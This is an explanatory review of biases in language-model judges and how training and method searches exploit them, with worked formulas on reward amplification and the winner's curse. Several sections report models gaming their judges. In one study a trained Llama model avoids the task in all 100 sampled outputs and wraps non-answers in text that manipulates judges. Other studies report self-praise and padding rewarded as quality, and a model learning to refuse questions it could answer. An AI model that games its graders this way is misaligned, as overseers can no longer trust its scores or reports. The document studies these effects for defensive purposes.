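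The two studies used different judges, but their methods also matter. A judge can easily call a tie between two identical answers, whereas order may affect its verdict when it can barely separate two different ones. Soumik also ran real answer pairs in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 32.8% of pairs. Some were ordinary ties, but a judge with no average preference for the first answer can evidently still give a different verdict when the order changes.

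### Self-preference

Ansari and colleagues found that every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average, with all names hidden. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. They measured it by taking the average rank that the seven other judges gave an answer and subtracting the rank that its author gave it. They compared ranks for the same answer because a judge that ranks its own answers first may simply write the best ones.

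These figures can't be used to rank the models by fairness, because a model that the other judges already rank highly has little room to raise itself. The other judges gave Claude Opus 5's answers an average rank of about 2.0, so Opus could raise them by only one place, and its bias of 0.97 is nearly the maximum. Raw scores can also mislead. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale of 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. Terra probably scores all answers harshly, but its own less so.

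Revealing each answer's author to the judges lowered their average bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions, so they were probably responding to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it cites. In simulated patient consultations, the bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found that self-preference bias had no common direction across 20 models. Outside judges GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored all the models' answers to 100 questions. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. Each model then compared its own answer with an equally good one, in both orders. Yang and colleagues measured bias as the rate at which a model chose its own answer both times, minus the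 rate at which it chose a designated answer both times when other models had written both answers.

Eight models significantly favored their own answers, nine significantly disfavored them, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%, a bias of −0.229. Newer versions were not reliably less biased. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a bias of +0.226, while the earlier DeepSeek-V3-0324 had a bias of +0.024.

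Yang and colleagues intended the baseline to remove general preferences for style and length, but it cannot remove them completely. When other models wrote both answers, either one could be the designated answer, so a preference for bullet points averages out. But if the judge's own answers contain more bullet points than usual, the same preference makes it choose them more often. This matters little when choosing a training method, because outputs that resemble the judge's own would benefit in either case.

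The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is negative, whereas Ansari and colleagues found a positive one for its successor, Claude Sonnet 5. The versions and questions differ, but the sign may also depend on which models decide that two answers are equally good. If GPT-5 and Gemini give credit for something in Claude's answers that Claude does not, Claude will appear to underrate its own answers.

Some apparent self-preference may also be error. A model that got a question wrong is likely to be poor at judging other answers to it, and may pick its own wrong answer for that reason. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes measuring self-preference as how much more often a judge prefers its own wrong answer than it prefers a wrong answer from a model of similar ability.

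Judges' preference for their own kind of output can also be small. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. A judge's character shifted its scores, but judges favored stories from their own character or model family only slightly. To the extent that the shift is the same for every story, it just makes a judge harsher or more lenient overall, and it would cancel when a search compares methods. A preference for the judge's own kind of output would still affect the comparison, and if strong, it could keep the search from selecting a method that teaches a model to write more like a skilled person.

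### Preference for related models

Judges may also favor models trained on the judges' own answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The three "teachers" answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models on each teacher's answers, then had the teachers judge the resulting students against each other.

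The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers. The scores ranged from −1.5% to 37.1%. In a symmetrical case, a score of 37% would mean that each student wins about 69% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 31% when the other teacher does, so the choice of judge determines which student wins more often.

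All the large scores came from comparisons involving Gemini. Scores between GPT-4o and Llama were never above 2.3%, but either could still be biased, because the measure compares two judges with each other and does not detect preferences they share. Leakage increased with the share of the judge's own text in the training data and was highest for the smallest students. It also appeared when the judge and the teacher were different models from one family, or when one descended from the other.

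This experiment is closer to method selection than the others here, because the students differed only in their data recipe. A team that uses one model both to generate training data and to compare data recipes would have this bias in its results from the first round.

### Rubric order, score labels and neighboring rules

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed the scoring instructions but kept the answers the same. They listed the descriptions of scores 1 to 5 in reverse or random order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. GPT-4o gave a different score to 16–28% of answers and Qwen3-8B to 28–46%, depending on the change and the set of answers. The average change in GPT-4o's scores was at most 0.34 points.

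Accuracy sometimes improved and sometimes worsened. Roman numerals usually brought GPT-4o's scores closer to the trusted scores, but they usually made Qwen3-8B less accurate. Including a sample answer worth full marks changed about 46% of GPT-4o's scores and improved its agreement with human scores. When the sample answer was worth fewer marks, several judges' scores moved toward the sample's.

The number of rules in the prompt has a more predictable effect. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, had judges check whether a response broke a rule, first with the rule alone and then as part of a larger set. When the verdicts differed, the judge was almost always more lenient with the larger set, and the inconsistency grew with the number of rules. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that advice to give melatonin to a 10-year-old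 broke a rule on regulated advice, but found no violation when it checked the whole rulebook. If a team adds criteria to its rubric during a search, its judge may report fewer violations even though the models haven't improved.

### Anchoring on earlier scores

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, the prompt also described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and an earlier score. That score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about the text.

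Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when shown this record. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores dropped by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.3 70B's changed by only 0.03. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1. For one text examined more closely, GPT-4.1's scores shifted by almost the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the presence of a record seems to matter more than the score in it. The experiment does not separate the effect of the earlier score from that of the attempt number, and it did not test high earlier scores, which might push later ones up.

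A method search builds up this kind of record. The proposer in the earlier example needs the list of past losses and their scores, but the judge does not. If the list is included in the judge's prompt, each new method has a handicap that the baseline did not, because no earlier scores existed when the judge graded the baseline. The handicap would cancel out if the judge saw the same record for every method, but the record changes with each round.

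Anchoring can also preserve an early mistake. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a set of 222 business messages that an older classifier had mislabeled. It labeled 21.6% of them correctly when it saw only the message, and 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label. Regrading a method may therefore fail to correct an unlucky first score if the judge can see that score. On the one text where they tried it, telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the record did not reduce the drop. On a second set of messages, which the classifier had labeled correctly, the same instruction removed the loss of accuracy from seeing a false label. Leaving earlier scores out of the prompt avoids the problem.

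### Biases outside the usual list

JudgeBiasBench also covers cues such as a confident tone and invented citations. A confident tone flipped 6 to 12% of correct verdicts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi-K2, but 68% of those by Prometheus 7B, a model fine-tuned for judging. Invented citations flipped 3% of Claude's verdicts and 11% of DeepSeek-R1's. Accuracy on ordinary pairs predicted flip rates poorly. For example, two reward models with 83% accuracy had overall flip rates of 11% and 23%.

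A fixed list of biases will miss some, so *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for new ones. A large model rewrites the worse answer in a pair to trigger a known bias, and the judge compares the two answers and explains its verdict. When the judge is wrong, the large model reads the explanation and names a bias that might be responsible. It then rewrites a separate set of test answers to trigger the suspected bias. If the judge makes more errors on the rewritten set, the method adds the bias to its list and repeats the cycle.

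Lai and colleagues found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models. The biases include a preference for novel information and a preference for answers that match the source text word for word. The counts are probably too high, because a bias was counted if it raised the error rate at all, with no test of whether chance could explain the increase. On average, the biases raised error rates by 6.9 percentage points. Within one family of models, larger judges had fewer biases: 48 at 1.5 billion parameters, 27 at 7 billion and 19 at 14 billion.

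### Which biases a training method can exploit

None of these experiments trained a model against the judge's score, so we infer which biases a training method can exploit from how each bias works.

Training can change length, formatting, confidence of tone and resemblance to the judge in every answer a model writes, so the judge's bonus for these properties applies to every prompt. This can happen without anyone intending it, as in the earlier example, where the squared loss happened to produce longer answers. The direction of the bias can also differ between judges, so a search can favor padded answers under a judge that rewards padding and terse ones under a judge that penalizes it.

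A method can't influence a random presentation order, so position bias helps each method about half the time and adds only noise. A method also can't influence the rubric order or score labels. If these stay fixed, much of their effect is to shift all methods' scores by the same amount.

A bias that a method can't exploit can still distort a comparison if the team's setup triggers it unevenly, for example by always showing the baseline first. In JudgeBiasBench, a statement in the prompt that 90% of people preferred the worse answer flipped 9 to 23% of correct verdicts by the four general-purpose models above. A method can't control the team's prompt, but it could train a model to include a similar cue in its answers, such as a claim that most experts agree with them.

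## What happens to a judge's bias inside one training run

If the judge that supplies the reward in reinforcement learning gives slightly higher scores to answers with bullet points, the model can end up using bullet points almost everywhere. Each update makes the higher-scoring answers a little more likely, so the next batch contains more of them for the judge to reward.

### How a small preference grows

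With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, training ideally multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the judge's score. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this form to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it independently.

Suppose that bulleted and plain answers to a prompt are equally good, but the judge adds a bonus $b$ to the bulleted ones. Quality contributes the same factor to both, so it cancels, and only the bonus changes the odds:

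$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{bulleted})}{P_{\text{new}}(\text{plain})} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(\text{bulleted})}{P_{\text{old}}(\text{plain})}\; e^{b/\beta}$$

If scores run from 0 to 1, the bonus for bullet points is 0.1, and the starting model uses them in 10% of its answers, then that share rises to 23% with $\beta = 0.1$. It rises to 94% with $\beta = 0.02$ and to more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.01$.

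The bonus can also outweigh a real drawback. If bulleted answers are worse by 0.04 and the judge takes that into account, they still have a net scoring advantage of 0.06. At $\beta = 0.02$, their share rises from 10% to 69%. The average score rises by about 0.035, while average true quality falls by about 0.024.

In practice, answers that share a feature get a range of scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a feature becomes more common exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among answers with the feature than among answers without it. They use this general rule to study why models become more likely to endorse a user's false beliefs. The rule amounts to comparing average scores when optimization is weak (large $\beta$), but the few highest scores largely determine the result as optimization gets stronger. For example, suppose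 10% of answers are bulleted. Plain answers all score 0.5, while 95% of bulleted answers score 0.4 and the other 5% score 0.9. Bulleted answers score lower on average, and with $\beta = 1$ their share falls slightly, to 9.4%. With $\beta = 0.05$ it rises to 94%, although a team that checked the judge's average scores for the two formats would have expected it to fall.

### Which flaws a run finds

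The formula describes an ideal end point, and a real run may stop well before it. A run also can't reinforce a feature that never appears in the model's answers. Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and the update favors those that score above the group's average. If none of those answers has the feature, the update doesn't reinforce it.

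Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether they could predict which of a judge's flaws a model would exploit first. For each kind of worthless answer a judge might accept, they multiplied the rate at which the model produces it by the rate at which the judge accepts it, and called the product the flaw's exposure. They then trained a small model on mathematics problems against seven different judges. The model exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first flaw in only 6 of those runs.

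Lyu and colleagues had to plant these answers in the model's fine-tuning data because the original model produced such answers only 19 times in about 175,000. Their result therefore concerns which flaw comes first once a model produces several of them fairly often. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary runs go wrong. But most models already produce headings, extra length and a confident tone all the time, so a judge's preference for one of these should have high exposure from the first step.

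Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied features of this more ordinary kind in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reward hacking means gaining reward without gaining true quality. The researchers added a bonus of 0.5 to a rubric judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise, and separately recorded the score without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In the other two, the model never found the bonus, possibly because it so rarely produced the feature.

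The bonus for self-praise did the most damage. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the starting model scored 42.8. Training without any bonus raised this to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Self-praise was also among the slowest features to spread. Early in training it appeared mostly in answers that failed the task, whereas features that appeared about equally often in good and bad answers spread sooner. A short trial run can therefore show little sign of a bias that would do serious damage in a longer run.

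### A stronger judge in place of true quality

Wang and colleagues knew the size of the bias because they had added it. Measuring a judge's natural biases would require establishing the true quality of very many answers. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters to define true quality. This "gold" judge labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against one of the small reward models and scored the result with the gold judge. In this setup, any gap that opens between the two scores comes from the small model's errors.

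The gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Researchers call this overoptimization. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score followed $d(a - c\,d)$ for picking the best of $n$ outputs and $d(a - c\log d)$ for reinforcement learning, where $a$ and $c$ depend on the reward model. For picking the best of $n$, the gain peaks at $d = a/(2c)$ and falls to zero at $d = a/c$. Larger reward models, and ones with more training data, gave better gold scores. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It kept the model closer to its starting point but did not raise the gold score at any given distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and found that a different curve, which combines a square root and a logarithm, fits both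 kinds of optimization well.

### When the gold judge is fooled too

Liu and colleagues applied the gold-judge design to judges that are language models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale of 0 to 9, and they used the scores to fine-tune Qwen3 models as judges. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then learned to match its scores through reinforcement learning.

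Each judge then supplied the reward for three starting models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The runs lasted up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge scored checkpoints on 1,000 prompts that the models had not trained on.

With non-reasoning judges, the outcome matched the 2022 pattern. Most of the trained models eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores rose for a time and then collapsed. With larger judges, the gold score peaked higher and collapsed later, but it still collapsed. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of KL penalty with the 14-billion-parameter judge, and the gold score still collapsed in every run where the training reward became high. Giving that judge a rubric that the gold judge had written for each prompt didn't help either.

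With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. This rise does not show that reasoning judges solve the problem. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from the Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. In all of them, the model avoided the task and surrounded its non-answer with text that led a judge to treat it as the correct response. The gold judge's prompt already warned about answers written to manipulate the score, and several rewrites of the prompt aimed at this strategy failed to make the judge notice it.

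The same kind of output also fooled a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. On its creative writing prompts, the trained Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put it above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. GPT-4.1 was given different prompts and compared answers in pairs, whereas the training judge had scored them one at a time. The exploit worked less well on Arena-Hard's harder, more technical prompts, where the model scored 39%. But a second Llama model, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the hard prompts, again with outputs that manipulate the judge. The trained Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark, so the exploit does not always transfer this well.

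Teams often use a second judge to check whether a gain is real, but these results show that disagreement between the judges is more informative than agreement. If the second judge's score falls while the first one's rises, something has gone wrong, as the gold judge's scores correctly revealed for the non-reasoning judges. If both scores rise, the model may have improved, or it may have found something that works on both judges. The second explanation is more likely when the judges are related. Here the reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, and OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. When reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning without the imitation stage, the exploits that worked on them did not fool the gold judge. The imitation may therefore have passed on the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a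 review of errors in automated grading, describes the reasoning judges as moving the hacking to the gold judge.

A less closely related set of checkers did catch the problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with rubric rewards and had three frontier models from different companies recheck the verdicts. They took the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured the share that all three checkers rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. With gpt-oss-120b, a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The models trained with gpt-oss-120b also had a different problem that checking individual verdicts would not find. When frontier judges compared whole answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%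 of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers*. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate and less concise.

### Agreement on fixed answers is a poor guide

Developers usually choose a judge by how well it agrees with trusted scores on a fixed set of answers. In the Liu study, this agreement did not predict which judge, when used for training, would produce the model that the gold judge rated higher.

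| Judge | Agreement with gold judge on fixed answers | Gold score of trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 85.1 | Low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Low |
| Qwen3-14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| Qwen3-14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |

The "high" entries should be interpreted cautiously because the gold standard was itself a model, and it gave its best scores to outputs that a human reader would reject at a glance.

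Agreement also failed to predict the outcome of training in an experiment without a gold judge. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three standard benchmarks. Each judge supplied the reward for a copy of Qwen3-8B. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but on tests of science, coding and instruction following, the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the average score of the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on reasons that did not match the reference reasons, such as a preference for bulleted lists where the real difference was empathy. The figure for Qwen3-14B was 40%. Two judges are too few to establish that bad reasons caused the collapse, but the explanation is plausible, since a judge that is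 right for a superficial reason will also reward the superficial feature when it appears alone.

Benchmark accuracy also counts every wrong verdict equally. In a training run, errors on answers the model never writes have little effect, but a single error on an answer it easily produces can teach it to give that answer habitually. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors are harmless or even helpful in training, and it proposes accuracy measures that weight errors by harm. These measures usually predict the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy does, although the correlation can still be weak. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which presents a benchmark for reward models, similarly concludes that high accuracy on the benchmark is necessary for good training but does not guarantee it.

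### Training runs with an answer key

Some experiments train on questions with known answers and hide those answers from the judge, so they don't need a model as the gold standard. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems against eight judges, in 12 combinations. Judges accepted a growing share of answers in every combination where Wang recorded this, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points. For example, the share of one model's answers accepted by a judge with 3 billion parameters rose from 57% to 91%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. When Wang used the answer key as the reward, the larger of the two models gained about 5 points. The smaller one showed no clear gain even then, so its flat accuracy cannot be attributed to the judges.

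Wang also found that judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones ended up less deeply fooled, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Accuracy on fixed answers is therefore useful for comparing judges that differ widely, but not for choosing between judges that are already close, which developers have to do more often.

The models in these runs exploited judges that accept too much. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied judges that reject too many correct answers to one kind of question. They trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for abstaining. At a strict setting, the judges accepted between 13% and 45% of correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire or Yugoslavia. After training with those judges,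 Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 89% to 98% of the former capitals it had known, though it still answered almost all questions about present-day ones. It had not forgotten the answers, since it got 95% of the refused capitals right when Yue and Vance blocked the phrase "I don't know".

Only 12 of the 750 training questions were about former capitals and already answered correctly by the model. In one test, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts and changed only those on these 12 questions. The trained model refused 5% of new questions about former capitals when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected.

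When a judge wrongly rewarded a single answer, the model memorized it for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. But when a judge rewarded long answers in general, the model wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Scattered errors act as noise and mostly affect the questions where they occur, while a judge's bias for or against a recognizable kind of question or style becomes a general rule in the model, often a more extreme one than the judge's own.

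Yue and Vance also tried a majority vote of five judges. Because the judges shared a doubt, the two models still lost 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. The loss barely showed in overall figures. Models trained with the judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models that abstained equally often after training with random rejections. A team comparing the two methods by accuracy and abstention rate would have found them about equal.

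## How picking the best-scoring method turns bias into apparent progress

Suppose a team tries 100 training methods and keeps the one whose answers get the highest average score. The winner is probably a good method, but luck and a judge that overrates its answers have probably raised its score too. A short calculation shows how much of the winner's lead comes from quality, luck and judge bias.

### One round of selection

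Each method's average score is the sum of three parts:

$$S = Q + B + E$$

Here $Q$ is the method's true quality, $B$ is the judge's bias toward that method and $E$ is noise, each relative to the average candidate. The bias is the judge-method interaction from the Rasch equation with its sign reversed, so a positive $B$ means extra leniency. The judge's severity cancels because it shifts every method equally. The noise includes luck in the grading, the choice of test prompts and the training run.

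We assume that the three parts are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) across methods, with standard deviations $\sigma_Q$, $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_E$. The scores then also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma_S = \sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_B^2+\sigma_E^2}$.

Let $\kappa_n$ be the average value of the largest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner of $n$ methods therefore scores, on average, $\kappa_n\sigma_S$ above the average candidate. A table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives $\kappa_n$ as about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100.

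To find how much of that lead is quality, regress quality on score. The slope is the covariance of the two, which is $\sigma_Q^2$, divided by the variance of the score, $\sigma_S^2$. A method that scores one point higher is thus $\sigma_Q^2/\sigma_S^2$ points better on average. The team chooses by score alone, so the same slope applies to the winner:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{winner}}] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_S^2}\times\kappa_n\sigma_S = \kappa_n\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_S}$$

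Putting $\sigma_B^2$ in the numerator gives the part of the lead due to bias, and putting $\sigma_E^2$ there gives the part due to noise. Each part is proportional to its variance, so a bias with half the standard deviation of quality contributes only a quarter as much to the lead as quality does.

The table applies the formula to 100 methods. In the first row, the standard deviation is 1 unit for quality and 0.5 units each for bias and noise. On the earlier team's 10-point scale, a unit might be 0.1 points. Reducing the noise to 0.5 units would then take about 900 graded answers per method, even if grading were the only source of noise.

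| Standard deviations (quality, bias, noise) | Winner's apparent lead | Quality part | Bias part | Noise part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.07 | 2.05 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.93 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0 | 1.46 | 0.39 | 1.08 | 0 |

In the first row, two thirds of the lead is real, so the search has worked reasonably well. The judge's biases average zero across the candidates, but it overrates the winner about 86% of the time.

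The second row shows the result if the team scores each method often enough to remove all noise. The real gain rises from 2.05 to 2.24, which may well justify the extra scoring. The bias part also rises, from 0.51 to 0.56, because luck no longer affects which method wins, so leniency has more influence.

In the third row, where the candidates differ little in true quality, the winner still appears almost 2 units better than average, but only 0.29 of that is real. Removing the noise here adds 0.10 to the quality part and 0.26 to the bias part.

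Changing the number of methods changes every part of the apparent lead by the same proportion. With 10 methods and the standard deviations in the first row, the apparent lead is 1.88 and the real gain is 1.26, which is still two thirds of the lead. In this model, comparing more methods never makes the winner worse, and any damage from bias comes from its size relative to the real differences between methods.

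### The winner's curse

The first winner's score overstates its advantage by half. This is the winner's curse, which can occur even when the judge is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Optimizer's curse*, quotes the paper's simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then overstates its option's value by 0.85 on average.

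*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, distinguishes several ways to measure the winner's curse. In the first row of the table, the winner's score exceeds its true quality of 2.05 by 1.02. It exceeds the quality of the best method in the pool by only 0.56, since the best of 100 has an expected quality of 2.51. A third quantity, the quality the team loses by choosing on the judge's score, is 2.51 − 2.05 = 0.46, so a badly inflated score can accompany a fairly good choice.

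If the team knew the three standard deviations, it could multiply the winner's lead by two thirds to estimate the true gain. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of error as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat because it can be corrected this way. But the adjustment shrinks every method's lead by the same factor, so it changes the claimed gain but not which method is chosen. Estimating $\sigma_B$ also requires a trusted measure of quality for at least some of the methods.

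Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the part of the winner's curse that comes from noise. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop adopted the highest-scoring one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test items. They scored responses against answer keys, so no judge's bias was involved, and used 600 other items to measure how good each instruction really was.

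After 20 rounds with a 16-item test set, the final instruction's score exceeded its accuracy on the 600 items by 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the task and model. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang also found that the claimed gain could be checked with little extra testing, by scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 items not used in the search. This removed the average overstatement, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

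A similar check with a biased judge would remove only the inflation due to noise. If the judge overrates long answers, it will overrate them on 64 new prompts as well. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves a related result about statistical models that recommend treatments. In its example, the model is accurate on past data, the past treatments were random, and some data is held out for evaluation. But the form of the model is slightly wrong, and the treatment it rates best achieves nothing. The model is accurate for the treatments people had been using, but choosing the one it rates best selects a treatment for which it is inaccurate.

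### How the bias compounds over many rounds

Most searches create new methods by modifying the best one so far. If that method won partly because the judge favors long answers, its variants will probably produce long answers too and get the same undeserved boost in the next round, so the bias accumulates. If the team rescores every method on new prompts, the luck in the winner's score doesn't carry over in this way, because each round has new random errors.

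Reusing the same test items also makes luck persist, but Hu and Tang point out that this can restrain a search. An instruction that was lucky on those items has an inflated score, so a new version without the same luck has to be much better to replace it. An inherited bias doesn't restrain the search in this way, because it inflates the new versions' scores too.

Real improvements and gains from judge bias both accumulate, but the bias's share of the total grows if real improvements run out sooner. A model's size and training data limit how much better its answers can get, and a search tends to find the large, easy gains first. The judge's bias toward formatting or confidence may remain exploitable long afterwards, although this also has a limit, since adding headings can't keep raising scores once every answer has them.

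Suppose each round tests 100 variants of the last winner, and the variants on average match it in quality and bias. The standard deviation of quality falls from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0.3, while those of bias and noise stay at 0.5.

| Round | Quality added | Bias added | Total quality | Total bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | 0.51 | 2.05 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 3.02 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 3.31 | 2.00 |

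In the third round, bias adds almost three times as much to the score as quality does. The example also overstates how much quality improves, because random changes to a good method usually make it worse. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4 to 39% of new instructions after the first rewrite were better than the one they would replace.

In tests of GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically, the real share of the reported gain fell from about half to 6% when GEPA started from a better prompt. Starting from a plain prompt for question classification, and using 16 items to choose between versions, GEPA reported a gain of 38.8 points, of which 19.2 were real. Starting from the best prompt it had already found, it reported another 25.0 points, of which 1.6 were real. The false part of both gains came from noise, and using more items greatly reduced it. A judge's bias should likewise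 make up more of the reported gain as real gains become scarce, but using more items would not reduce that bias.

Bias can also compound when the judge supplies the training reward, because methods then differ more in how far they exploit the judge's bias, which increases $\sigma_B$. In the earlier example of a judge that adds 0.1 to bulleted answers, training raised the share of such answers from 10% to 23% with a strong KL penalty and to 94% with a weaker one. The judge therefore overrates the first model by 0.023 on average and the second by 0.094. With a fair reward, both models would have stayed near 10%, and the judge would have overrated each by about 0.01.

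In the first row of the selection table, doubling $\sigma_B$ from 0.5 to 1 raises the winner's apparent lead from 3.07 to 3.76 but lowers its real gain from 2.05 to 1.67. The team would therefore report more progress even though its chosen method improved the model less. If every method exploited the judge equally, the ranking would still be correct, but the scores would overstate the quality of every model.

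Researchers who evaluate search engines have a similar concern about ranking systems that are trained on a language model's labels and then scored by a language model. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) calls this circularity and notes that the size of such combined biases is largely unknown. It also warns of the opposite risk, that the judge may penalize a new approach because the two assess relevance differently.

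### When amplification does not follow

If a judge's bias is the same for every method, $\sigma_B$ is zero and bias adds nothing to the winner's lead. Bias that varies only slightly between methods also has little effect when the methods differ widely in quality. With standard deviations of 1 for quality and 0.1 for bias, and no noise, bias makes up only about 1% of the winner's lead.

The bias may also be related to quality. If $c$ is the correlation between them across methods, the bias part of the winner's lead becomes

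$$\kappa_n\,\frac{\sigma_B^2 + c\,\sigma_Q\sigma_B}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\sigma_S^2$ now includes an extra $2c\,\sigma_Q\sigma_B$. With the standard deviations in the first row of the table and $c = -0.5$, the numerator is zero, so on average the judge's bias doesn't inflate the winner's score at all. A judge could have such a bias if it marks down the strongest work more than the rest, as some of Sunkavalli's judges did.

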